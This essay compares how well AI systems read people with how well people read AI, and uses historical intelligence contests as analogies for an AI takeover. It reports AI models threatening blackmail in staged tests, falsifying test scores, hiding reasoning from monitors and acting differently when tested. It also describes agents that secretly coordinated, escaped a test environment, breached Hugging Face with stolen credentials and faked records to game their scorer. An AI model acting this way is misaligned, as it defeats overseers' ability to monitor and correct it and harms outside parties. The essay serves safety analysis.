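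Training a model on past experiments improves its predictions further. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. On studies outside its training data, its predicted spread of answers was 26 percent closer to the real one than the original model's, and 13 percent closer than that of GPT-4o, a commercial model. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a more ambitious project that used more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Its developers claimed that such a model could predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, but critics dispute what it was actually predicting.

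Individuals are much harder to predict. Researchers build a "digital twin" of someone by giving a language model that person's earlier answers and asking it to answer new questions as the person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that detailed twins did better than simpler AI personas, but that their answers correlated only modestly with the real people's, about as strongly as height correlates with intelligence.

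Another team had reported a much higher correlation, mainly because it measured something easier. Suppose one customer rates chocolate 9 out of 10 and income tax 2, and another rates them 7 and 4. A program that predicts 8 and 3 for everybody will correctly predict that each customer prefers chocolate. Across many such questions it will look accurate for each person, but it can't identify which customer likes chocolate more. To find out whether a twin can distinguish people, researchers have to compare different people's answers to the same question, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test of personality questionnaires published in November, found that models still mostly stayed close to the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

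Suppose a digital twin's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's actual scores, which is about the correlation between height and intelligence. If scores follow a bell curve, the twin would pick the higher scorer of two people about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If an AI used such twins to pick the 100 most persuadable officials out of 10,000, the average official it picked would be half a standard deviation more persuadable than the mean, or more persuadable than about 70 percent of the officials. That would help an AI that could approach many people, but it would be little use if the AI needed the cooperation of one particular official.

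The people in these studies weren't trying to be unpredictable, but an opponent might be. Once an AI acted on a correct guess, the opponent could also learn what the AI had guessed.

### Whether the brain sets a limit

More data might improve the twins a lot, but Heninger argues that nobody could make an exact one. Measurements suggest that the brain is chaotic in some respects, and that small errors in a simulation of its neurons would typically grow by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. The horizon formula implies that measuring a brain a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by less than 14 seconds. Even a perfect physical copy would soon behave differently from the original in those respects.

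This would rule out one route to manipulation, in which an AI simulates a person, tries thousands of messages on the simulation and sends the one that works. An exact simulation might even do worse than rules of thumb, as a detailed weather model does when it forecasts too far ahead. Heninger thinks people predict one another largely by putting their own brains into a similar state, and that this may be hard to beat. If he is right, people would have an advantage over AI in reading one another, because an AI is built very differently. Biologists haven't come close to the limit. Heninger wrote in 2023 that nobody had made a simulation that behaved like the worm *C. elegans*, even though it has only 302 neurons and scientists have known their wiring since 1986.

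Heninger acknowledges large exceptions to the argument. Much of what people do isn't chaotic. Almost anyone will answer correctly when a colleague asks their name, whatever their individual neurons do. Where behaviour is chaotic, its statistics may still be predictable, as with the weather.

An AI can influence people using such statistics alone. In the persuasion experiments, the AI changed people's opinions without simulating their neurons. A campaign can test two messages on a few thousand voters and send the better one to everyone else without knowing how any single voter will react. In a conversation, an AI can also adjust its approach based on the other person's replies. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could make a guard obey with one perfectly chosen sentence, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could gradually win over a fair number of people.

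Heninger suggests using the most effective brainwashing people have done to one another as a rough guide to the upper limit of persuasion, and says that AI Impacts hasn't done this. He suspects the limit is fairly low for any one message. Hackenburg and colleagues' results fit that suspicion, since the AI did no better than coached debaters when it had to write as little as they did. The results also show that AI can gain an advantage in other ways, such as by writing much more.

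### What people can see inside an AI

People can examine an AI in ways they can't examine a human rival. Suppose a ministry suspects one of its negotiators of working for the other side. If the negotiator is an AI on the ministry's own computers, staff can record everything it reads and writes, measure its internal activity, and run a copy through the same meeting as often as they like. They can't look at a human negotiator's neurons, or make him relive a meeting with one sentence changed.

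The measurements are hard to interpret. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a method for interpreting them in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), they looked, for each word in the model's vocabulary, for the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. They could then list the words whose patterns were active at a given moment, including words the model never wrote.

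Changing a pattern can change the model's answer, which is evidence that the patterns do more than reflect decisions made elsewhere. When the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared on the list before the model answered 8. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. When they removed the most active patterns, the model still wrote fluently but could do hardly any multi-step reasoning.

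The researchers also used the method to learn what a model would do if it didn't suspect a test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never threatened blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" were on the list before it had written anything, which suggested that it had recognised the situation as staged. When the researchers suppressed those patterns and reran the test, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail, so a tester who had seen only its behaviour in the first run would have trusted it too much.

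The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. People also have to interpret the words it produces. As Claude Opus 4.6 decided to falsify a file of test scores, "realistic" appeared on its list, and Anthropic thinks this probably reflected an intention to make the false data look plausible. A model can also control these patterns to some extent. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the word for it was less active than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more active than when they didn't mention it. This control is imperfect, which for now helps people trying to read the model. Anthropic was studying its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on another model.

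### Written reasoning is becoming less reliable

Developers have so far relied more on an easier source, the chain of thought, which is text that a model writes for itself while working on a problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended reading it for signs that a model intended to misbehave, but warned that developers might easily lose the ability to monitor models this way (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

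In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at changing their written reasoning when asked to. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily hide anything in it. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra was much better at this. On reasoning of moderate length, it followed instructions to alter its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

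OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI emphasised that this evidence came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The less incriminating reasoning and the fewer flags could both reflect better behaviour. But people rely partly on monitoring to know how Astra behaves, so a fall in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model has become better at avoiding them.

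A chain of thought that looks honest may still leave out something that influenced the model's answer. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time on average.

There is far too much reasoning for human staff to read, so people could ask another AI to read it, but that AI can be fooled. Exame also reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. A perfect reasoner would have done no worse with the reasoning, because it could have ignored the extra text. The number of records is unknown, and other tests have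 found that reading the reasoning helps. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would be a serious problem for people who relied on one such model to monitor another.

AI models seem to be learning to recognise when people are testing them. OpenAI found that six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 84 percent of attempts at one test, but in only 5 to 24 percent of a sample of real programming sessions. An AI that can tell a test from ordinary work can behave differently in each.

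### Who knew what in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers and kept records of what they did, but still took a long time to understand what had happened.

OpenAI noticed a problem on 4 July, a week before the break-in, when the agents' activity caused an outage in one of its internal services. It fixed a flaw and deleted messages that the agents had been leaving for one another, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, but within days the agents found another way to communicate. They entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face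 announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it had been affected.

On 19 July OpenAI discovered an attack on its infrastructure. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attackers, nine days after they had broken in.

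Investigators later reconstructed much of what the agents did and why. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its logs and could date the first to 02:28 on 9 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI also let outside investigators spend a total of six days at the company examining its records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts. These include the agents' raw reasoning, written as they decided what to do, which detectives rarely have for a human crime. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The reason agents gave most often was that they wanted to learn how the program scoring their tests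 worked.

The agents were skilled enough to break into two companies, but they got a basic fact about the people testing them wrong. After reading a published paper about the test, many of them believed that the scoring program would fail them for obvious cheating. Much of what they did afterwards was an attempt to get around this check, which didn't exist.

The records weren't entirely trustworthy either. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained output that agents had deliberately faked, although every case the outside investigators found was an easily noticed experiment. They found no successful changes to the original records in the week they studied. OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to 7–13 July and to the agents' behaviour, so the investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or what happened later.

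Despite having good records, OpenAI took more than a week to understand the attack because nobody had connected the evidence in time. It has since expanded its monitoring, and in October it replayed the recorded incident through the new system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test because the system's designers already knew about the incident. A September incident, in which a model in training reached the internet without permission, is better evidence. OpenAI says the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

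### Whose view is improving faster

Researchers have no common scale for comparing how well AI systems and people read each other. They measure how well AI systems read people in correlations and points of opinion, and how well people read AI systems in missed violations and hours of delay.

AI has clearly become better at influencing people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people, and that one built for debating couldn't match professional debaters. By 2026 AI was beating champion debaters, though mainly by saying more. There is much less evidence that AI has become better at predicting particular individuals, and the results published in late 2026 were still poor.

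Tools for reading AI systems' internal activity have improved, and OpenAI now notices trouble faster. But the systems' written reasoning, which developers have found the easiest source to use, has become less dependable, and OpenAI expects this to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better basic training can reason more without writing anything down, and that some common training methods make models better at controlling what they do write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. The UK's AI Security Institute came to a similar view in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

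Developers have some control over how readable a model's reasoning is. Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes information through the same internal layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. Such a standard could slow the decline in readability, at least among companies that followed it.

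AI systems' ability to read people is probably improving faster than people's ability to read AI systems, but the evidence for this is thin. A better method of reading an AI's internal activity could reverse the trend within a year, and people would find it much harder to make themselves less readable. Most of what people can see depends on running the AI on computers they control. If an AI copied itself elsewhere, people could still study the copy they had kept, but they would no longer have records of what the other copy was doing, and that copy would still have everything the AI had learned about people.

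## What historical cases of unequal information show

No superintelligence has fought people for power, but people have often fought one another when one side knew much more. Useful questions about each contest are who knew what, whether they could act on it, whether the other side adapted, and what decided the outcome.

### Cortés and the Aztecs

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. By August 1521 he and his native allies had captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants before the war. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the ruler of the Inca Empire, which was even larger than the Aztec Empire. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) adds the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had taken ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Afonso usually had about a thousand soldiers,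 and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a huge territory quickly with only a modest lead in technology and cunning, even if it arrives knowing very little about the place, so an AI might not need godlike powers to take over. He thinks the conquistadors' main advantage, apart from their weapons, was experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, so they had some idea of how to win allies and which promises they could break, while the people they attacked had never dealt with such invaders. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had armed and trained them and then gone home, although they would have known the country far better than he did.

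The Aztecs observed the Spaniards closely. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, finds little evidence for the popular legend that they were helpless because they took Cortés for a returning god, and argues that the story took shape decades after the conquest. The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, had people watching the sea after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record how many men, horses and ships he had, and messengers followed the Spaniards from town to town. By the time the Spaniards reached the capital, Moctezuma had heard so much about their standard sermon that he asked them not to give it again.

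But he couldn't learn from these reports what lay behind the invasion. He asked priests and sages to search their books and traditions for an explanation, and they found almost nothing. In the forum thread *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected to find before reading a long history of the conquest. The quality of the Aztecs' reports surprised him. He also concluded that they didn't appreciate cannon and armed boats until they saw them in action, and never learned to use pikes well against cavalry. His source dated from the 1840s, and a critic in the thread recommended more recent histories. Still, the account fits Townsend's. The Aztecs were better observers than the Spaniards but worse at inferring what one army could do to the other.

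Even when Moctezuma understood the danger, he had few good options. Townsend argues that he knew the Spaniards won battles in open country, and that a bloody fight outside his capital would have encouraged his subjects to revolt. So he let them in. The Aztecs later drove them out, killing at least 400 Spaniards, and adapted quickly. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, and their canoeists learned to zigzag so that gunners couldn't aim at them. But when they captured a cannon, they had neither the powder nor the skill to use it, so they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from getting it back.

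The Spaniards made up for their ignorance by getting help from local people. Within weeks Cortés had interpreters who told him about the empire and its weaknesses, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The most important was a native woman called Malintzin. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, provided food, shelter, knowledge of the terrain and tens of thousands of warriors. About 1,000 Spaniards and 75,000 native warriors took part in the final campaign. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

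The Tlaxcalans misjudged what their new Spanish allies wanted. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that a victorious Mexican city usually demanded taxes and left local rulers alone. Spain, however, wanted direct control.

Historians and forum writers disagree about which cause mattered most. Townsend emphasises technology, because it helped the Spaniards keep their allies. Cortés could burn any village that opposed him, and several weeks into his last campaign he had lost only one man. Many allies left after the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, but by Cortés's account they came back once another ship brought powder and crossbows. Townsend thinks the Spaniards would have won eventually, on this expedition or a later one. Smallpox also devastated the besieged city, but Kokotajlo replies that it killed Cortés's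 Tlaxcalan allies too, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories.

He gives Cortés a better than 10 percent chance of winning without smallpox, partly because Cortés had already ruled Mexico for months through a captive Moctezuma. Townsend doubts that Cortés ever ruled this way. She thinks he was a guest in the city until about April 1520 and backdated Moctezuma's arrest in his letters because he needed the king to approve his illegal expedition. If she is right, Cortés largely invented one of the most striking examples of a few people controlling an empire through cunning.

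### Pizarro's ambush

The Inca ruler Atahualpa also knew where the invaders were. According to Macmillan, he invited them to the town of Cajamarca, planning to take their horses and best men for his army and kill the rest, and he had about 40,000 soldiers nearby. But Pizarro ambushed him first. Pizarro had talked to Cortés beforehand, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat. Adam Herring, a specialist in the period at SMU, told the university that the Incas were overconfident and didn't understand what horses and metal weapons could do.

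Atahualpa's defeat by the Spaniards is better evidence than the Mexican case that a lead in knowledge can decide a battle. One reliable report from Mexico might have persuaded him to stay behind his forts. But a civil war and an epidemic had already weakened the Inca empire, and Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* lists local allies among the causes of its fall. The Incas learned from the experience, and a later ruler, Manco Inca, destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But by then the Spaniards held the capital, and he couldn't retake it. They no longer needed surprise, because their first success had given them resources they could keep.

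### Reading the enemy's codes

The conquistadors brought weapons as well as knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Codebreaking is a cleaner test, because codebreakers supply only information.

By spring 1942 American codebreakers could read part of Japan's main naval code. They knew the Japanese were about to attack a place codenamed AF, and suspected that it was the island base of Midway. To check, they had the base report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down. Japanese radio operators soon reported that AF was short of water. Three American aircraft carriers were therefore waiting when four Japanese carriers arrived in June. The Japanese lost all four, and the Americans lost one.

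The decrypts put the American carriers in the right area, but the pilots still had to find the enemy. One group of dive-bombers did so only because its commander kept searching when fuel was low and then followed a lone Japanese destroyer. The historian Raymond Carr notes that three Japanese carriers were lost within five minutes and that the battle could have gone either way. He thinks American industry would eventually have won the war regardless. The Los Angeles Times article *A fight between spies and might* emphasises that knowledge of the Japanese plan offset the US Navy's weakness after Pearl Harbor. These views are compatible, since the decrypts could have greatly improved the American odds in one battle without affecting America's industrial advantage. Japan never realised how much the Americans were reading. In April 1943 a decrypted itinerary allowed American fighters to shoot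 down Admiral Yamamoto, who had planned the Midway attack.

In the Atlantic, information alone was enough for a time to cut shipping losses. Harry Hinsley, a historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, described this in a lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992). Ultra was the codename for intelligence from the enemy's most important ciphers. In the four months to the end of June 1941, German submarines sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Then Bletchley began reading the German navy's Enigma messages promptly, and the Admiralty sent convoys around the waiting submarines. Losses fell to 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Hinsley reports an estimate that this saved about 350 ships. Britain's escorts were weak at the time, so the ships survived mostly by avoiding the submarines.

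The advantage didn't last. When the submarines returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes in autumn 1942, they were using a new Enigma key that Bletchley couldn't read, and losses rose sharply. Bletchley broke the key in December, but by March 1943 there were so many submarines that convoys could no longer avoid them. The Allies won that spring by attacking the submarines with more escorts, better radar and aircraft that could cover the whole ocean. Hinsley thinks Ultra made this victory much more complete, though it was no longer enough by itself. The Germans were meanwhile reading an Allied convoy code. German investigators considered more than once whether Enigma was compromised, but blamed other causes.

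The better-informed side can lose if it is too weak to use what it knows, as happened on Crete in May 1941. British decrypts had given the island's commander, Bernard Freyberg, full details of the German plan to land troops by parachute and glider. The Germans badly underestimated the garrison of about 40,000. But the defenders had few heavy weapons and not enough radios, and the last British fighters had left the day before the attack. Freyberg also worried about a landing from the sea, and historians still argue about whether he misread the decrypts. During the first night, a New Zealand battalion that had lost contact with some of its companies withdrew from the hill above Maleme airfield. The Germans then flew in reinforcements and took the island. According to Hinsley, the forewarning helped the defenders inflict ruinous losses, and Germany never attempted another airborne invasion on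 that scale.

The fighting in North Africa was less one-sided. From January to June 1942 the Germans could read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which helped their commander, Erwin Rommel, drive the British back. In August the British learned the exact plan for his next offensive. Hinsley says they still didn't defeat him in the field. Rommel gave up after two days because attacks on his supply ships, also guided by decrypts, had destroyed 41 percent of the fuel sent to him in the second half of the month. At Alamein in October, the British had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as he did, and this mattered more than Ultra. Even with that advantage and a continuous supply of decrypts, they failed to cut off his retreat.

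### Keegan and Hinsley

The military historian John Keegan used several of these battles in his 2003 book *Intelligence in War* to argue that "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts". He accepted that armies without intelligence move blindly, but thought it rarely decided the outcome once they met. Michael Warner, in a review also called *Intelligence in War*, found this neither original nor controversial. The historian David Kahn had called intelligence a secondary factor in war in 1991, and Warner couldn't think of a working historian of the subject who disagreed.

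A Hoover Institution review objects that Keegan's own examples support the opposite conclusion. In 1862 the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson eluded much stronger Union forces in the Shenandoah Valley for as long as he knew the terrain better than they did. Keegan emphasised that the stronger side won in the end, while the review emphasises how long Jackson held out. The review also objects that if a historian breaks a battle down into dozens of causes, as Keegan does, no single cause will look decisive, and force would look unimportant too. The Los Angeles Times review argues that Keegan's case is weakest in the Atlantic, because a submarine's biggest problem was finding ships in a vast ocean.

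According to a British Academy profile, Hinsley called codebreaking a "war-shortener" and not a "war winner", and thought the war would have lasted at least one year longer without it, and perhaps two. Such an estimate requires imagining years of fighting that never happened, and Hinsley himself called that kind of history difficult and even dubious. If Germany had still been fighting in August 1945, for instance, the Americans might have used atomic bombs against it.

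Keegan and Hinsley disagree less than they seem to, because Keegan asked whether better information determined the winner and Hinsley asked how much time it saved. In the Second World War, the Allies had far more factories and men and could sustain a longer war, so better information could save them time without determining the winner. If the length of the tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year, so in a struggle with an AI, an information advantage that delayed the other side by a year could decide the outcome.

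### The deception before Normandy

In the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies combined good intelligence with deception. They had located nearly all of the 58 German divisions in the west. Hinsley counts two important errors in this intelligence. The Allies knew that the 21st Panzer Division was near Caen but not exactly where, so they failed to take the city in the first two days. They also missed an infantry division on the coast, which delayed their advance from two of the beaches.

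The Germans knew an invasion was coming but were very unsure where and when. The British had captured or recruited practically every German spy in Britain and used them to send false reports that a large army in south-east England was preparing to cross to the Pas-de-Calais. The army didn't exist, but dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic supported the story. After the landings, one of the double agents reported that Normandy was a diversion, and the Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

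The Allies could also read German messages to see whether the Germans believed the lies, and change any that weren't working. Few deceivers get such feedback. In a struggle with an AI, people might get it if they controlled everything the AI saw and could inspect its internal activity. An AI that handled a government's email would have the same advantage over the government.

The deception only had to delay German reinforcements until the Allies had enough men ashore, and the Allies already controlled the sea and the air. Without that control, the same lies might just have postponed an Allied defeat.

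### Warnings that leaders didn't believe

Warner criticises Keegan for leaving out strategic intelligence, which national leaders use to decide policy. In several of the most damaging failures of the twentieth century, leaders had good strategic warnings and rejected them.

Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Joseph Stalin received warnings from Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo, from his border forces and from Winston Churchill. Five days before the attack, his security service passed on a report from a source in the German air ministry that preparations were complete. Stalin scrawled an obscenity on it and called the source a spreader of disinformation. He had reasons to doubt the warnings. Britain stood to gain if he fought Germany, and earlier reports had given dates for an attack that did not come. The Germans also spread stories that the troops on his border were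 there to pressure him or were preparing to invade Britain. He expected Hitler to make demands before attacking.

The Soviet air force lost more than a thousand aircraft on the first day, and the Germans took about three million prisoners by the end of the year. Yet the Germans were badly informed too. In August the German army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote that they had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Surprise helped the Germans win enormous battles but did not win them the war, because the Soviet Union had enough land and people to survive its mistake.

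Israel made a similar mistake in 1973. Its military intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't attack without aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt. The first belief was correct until late 1972, when President Anwar Sadat dropped that condition. King Hussein of Jordan warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in person on 25 September. Late on 5 October, an Egyptian informant close to Sadat told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that war would begin the next day. The government only began to call up its reserves on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before the attack.

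Egypt had made its preparations look routine by holding repeated exercises near the Suez Canal. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 5 percent chance of war in a given month. If Egypt would certainly mass troops before a war, but also did so in 30 percent of peaceful months, seeing massed troops should have raised the analyst's estimate to about 15 percent. If extra exercises raised the 30 percent figure to 60 percent, seeing massed troops should have raised the estimate only to about 8 percent. Israel had also taken expensive precautions in spring 1973 against an attack that didn't come. A sceptical analyst could therefore have been reasoning well. But losing the first days of a war does far more harm than a false alarm, so even an 8 percent chance might have justified calling up the reserves.

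Israel recovered within days, crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army before the ceasefire. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died. Egypt later got the Sinai peninsula back by treaty, so it achieved much of what it wanted despite doing badly in the later fighting.

An AI acting for itself wouldn't have to persuade a leader like Stalin, but it could still hold on to a wrong theory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, kept believing a wrong theory about how their tests were scored.

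### Local knowledge in Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, American forces had far better surveillance than the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south. They photographed the country from the air, intercepted radio messages and dropped thousands of sensors along the supply route from the north to detect trucks. Villagers warned the Viet Cong of approaching patrols, and the guerrillas had spies in Saigon, including a correspondent for *Time* magazine. Pentagon analysts found that the communist side started most of the fighting and could therefore largely control its losses. An American division built its base at Cu Chi close to a large network of guerrilla tunnels, and attackers came out of them at night.

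Both sides adapted. The guerrillas hung up buckets of urine to fool airborne devices meant to detect people by smell, and the Americans recruited defectors who knew the tunnels and the villages. Local knowledge also had limits. In January 1968 the communists attacked dozens of towns and cities, hoping the people would rise up and join them. There was no general uprising, and the Viet Cong suffered heavy losses.

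Knowing the villages helped the guerrillas survive until the United States tired of the war, but it wasn't enough to win it. Supplies and soldiers from North Vietnam were also essential, and the north's regular army took Saigon with tanks in 1975. The Hoover Institution review cites guerrilla warfare as further evidence that intelligence matters, because guerrillas have to evade a stronger enemy's surveillance. On that account, local knowledge is itself an informational advantage that can offset an enemy's lead in sensors. People resisting an AI might have this advantage in their own offices and neighbourhoods, and so might an AI hiding among millions of computers on a network.

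### How often the better-informed side won

| Contest | Better-informed side | Could it act in time? | Did the other side adapt? | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Neither overall | Both could, but the Aztecs had fewer options | Yes, on both sides | The Spaniards and their native allies |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | Pizarro, about how to fight | Yes | Only after the ambush | Pizarro |
| Atlantic, late 1941 | Britain | Yes | Yes, in 1942 | Britain, for some months |
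| Crete, 1941 | Britain | Only partly | Yes, once an airfield was open | Germany |
| Midway, 1942 | United States | Yes | No | United States |
| Normandy, 1944 | The Allies | Yes | Too late | The Allies |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Germany, about the attack | Yes | Yes, over months | Germany at first, then the Soviet Union |
| Suez and Golan, 1973 | Egypt and Syria, about the attack | Yes | Yes, within days | Israel, after early defeats |
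| Vietnam | The guerrillas, locally | Yes | Partly | The communist side |

The side that knew more and had the strength to act usually won at first, but whether the other side recovered depended on what it had left. The Soviet Union and Israel recovered because they had reserves that the first attack didn't reach, while the Incas lost their ruler on the first day and their capital a year later. A sudden seizure of power by an AI would therefore be most dangerous if its first move also took away people's means of recovery, such as control of the power grid or the ability to shut down data centres.

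### Failed conquests and forgotten alarms

Nine famous contests can't show how often a lead in knowledge leads to victory, because writers choose cases with dramatic endings. Cortés and Pizarro succeeded, but four other Spanish expeditions failed. Juan Ponce de León died after fighting the Calusa in Florida in 1521. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded a settlement on the Georgia coast in 1526, but sickness and hostile neighbours destroyed it. Pánfilo de Narváez left Spain in 1527 with about 500 people, roughly as many as Cortés had taken to Mexico, and only four survived, according to Central New Mexico Community College's *The Conquest of Tenochtitlàn*. Hernando de Soto searched for another empire as rich as Peru and never found one. That makes two successes in six, not counting expeditions that hardly anyone remembers.

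These men had much the same equipment as the winners. *The Western Invasion* notes that the Florida expeditions often had hundreds of soldiers with muskets, horses and armour, and attributes their failure to native resistance. Native people could also use what they knew about the Spaniards against them. Paquiquineo, a Native man from Virginia, spent years among the Spaniards before going home in 1570 as interpreter to a Jesuit mission. According to The New York Review of Books, he led a revolt after the ships had left that killed all but one of the Europeans.

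Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region in one short period can't be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. This fairly answers the charge that the conquistadors were merely lucky, but it doesn't show that small forces usually win, because the failures happened mostly where there was no empire to take over. Macmillan makes a related point about the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture and kept some independence until the end of the seventeenth century. The critic in Kokotajlo's thread adds that the Portuguese took only scattered ports in India and East Africa and achieved little in China or Japan. With nearly 200 governments, the modern world is more like the Maya than the Incas in this respect, although many of those governments depend on the same few technology companies.

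Selection can also hide the importance of information. The British kept Ultra secret until the 1970s, so for thirty years historians explained victories without knowing that the winners had read the enemy's messages. Other secrets may never have come out. Ignored warnings have the opposite problem, because people remember the warnings that came before real attacks and forget the many false alarms. Stalin's agents look obviously right partly because we now know which of their reports came true.

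The comparison with AI has a deeper limit, because everyone in these contests was human and neither side was much cleverer than the other. Townsend insists that the gap between Spaniards and Aztecs was technological and is not evidence of a difference in intelligence. The British and German leads likewise came from a broken cipher or a well-placed spy. History therefore offers plenty of evidence about leads in observation and private information, but very little about an opponent that is much better at inferring and predicting from the same facts. Such an opponent might find uses for its knowledge that no general ever found, and might notice sooner when its own secrets had leaked. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence could do for an AI what experience did for the conquistadors, but none of these cases tests that idea.
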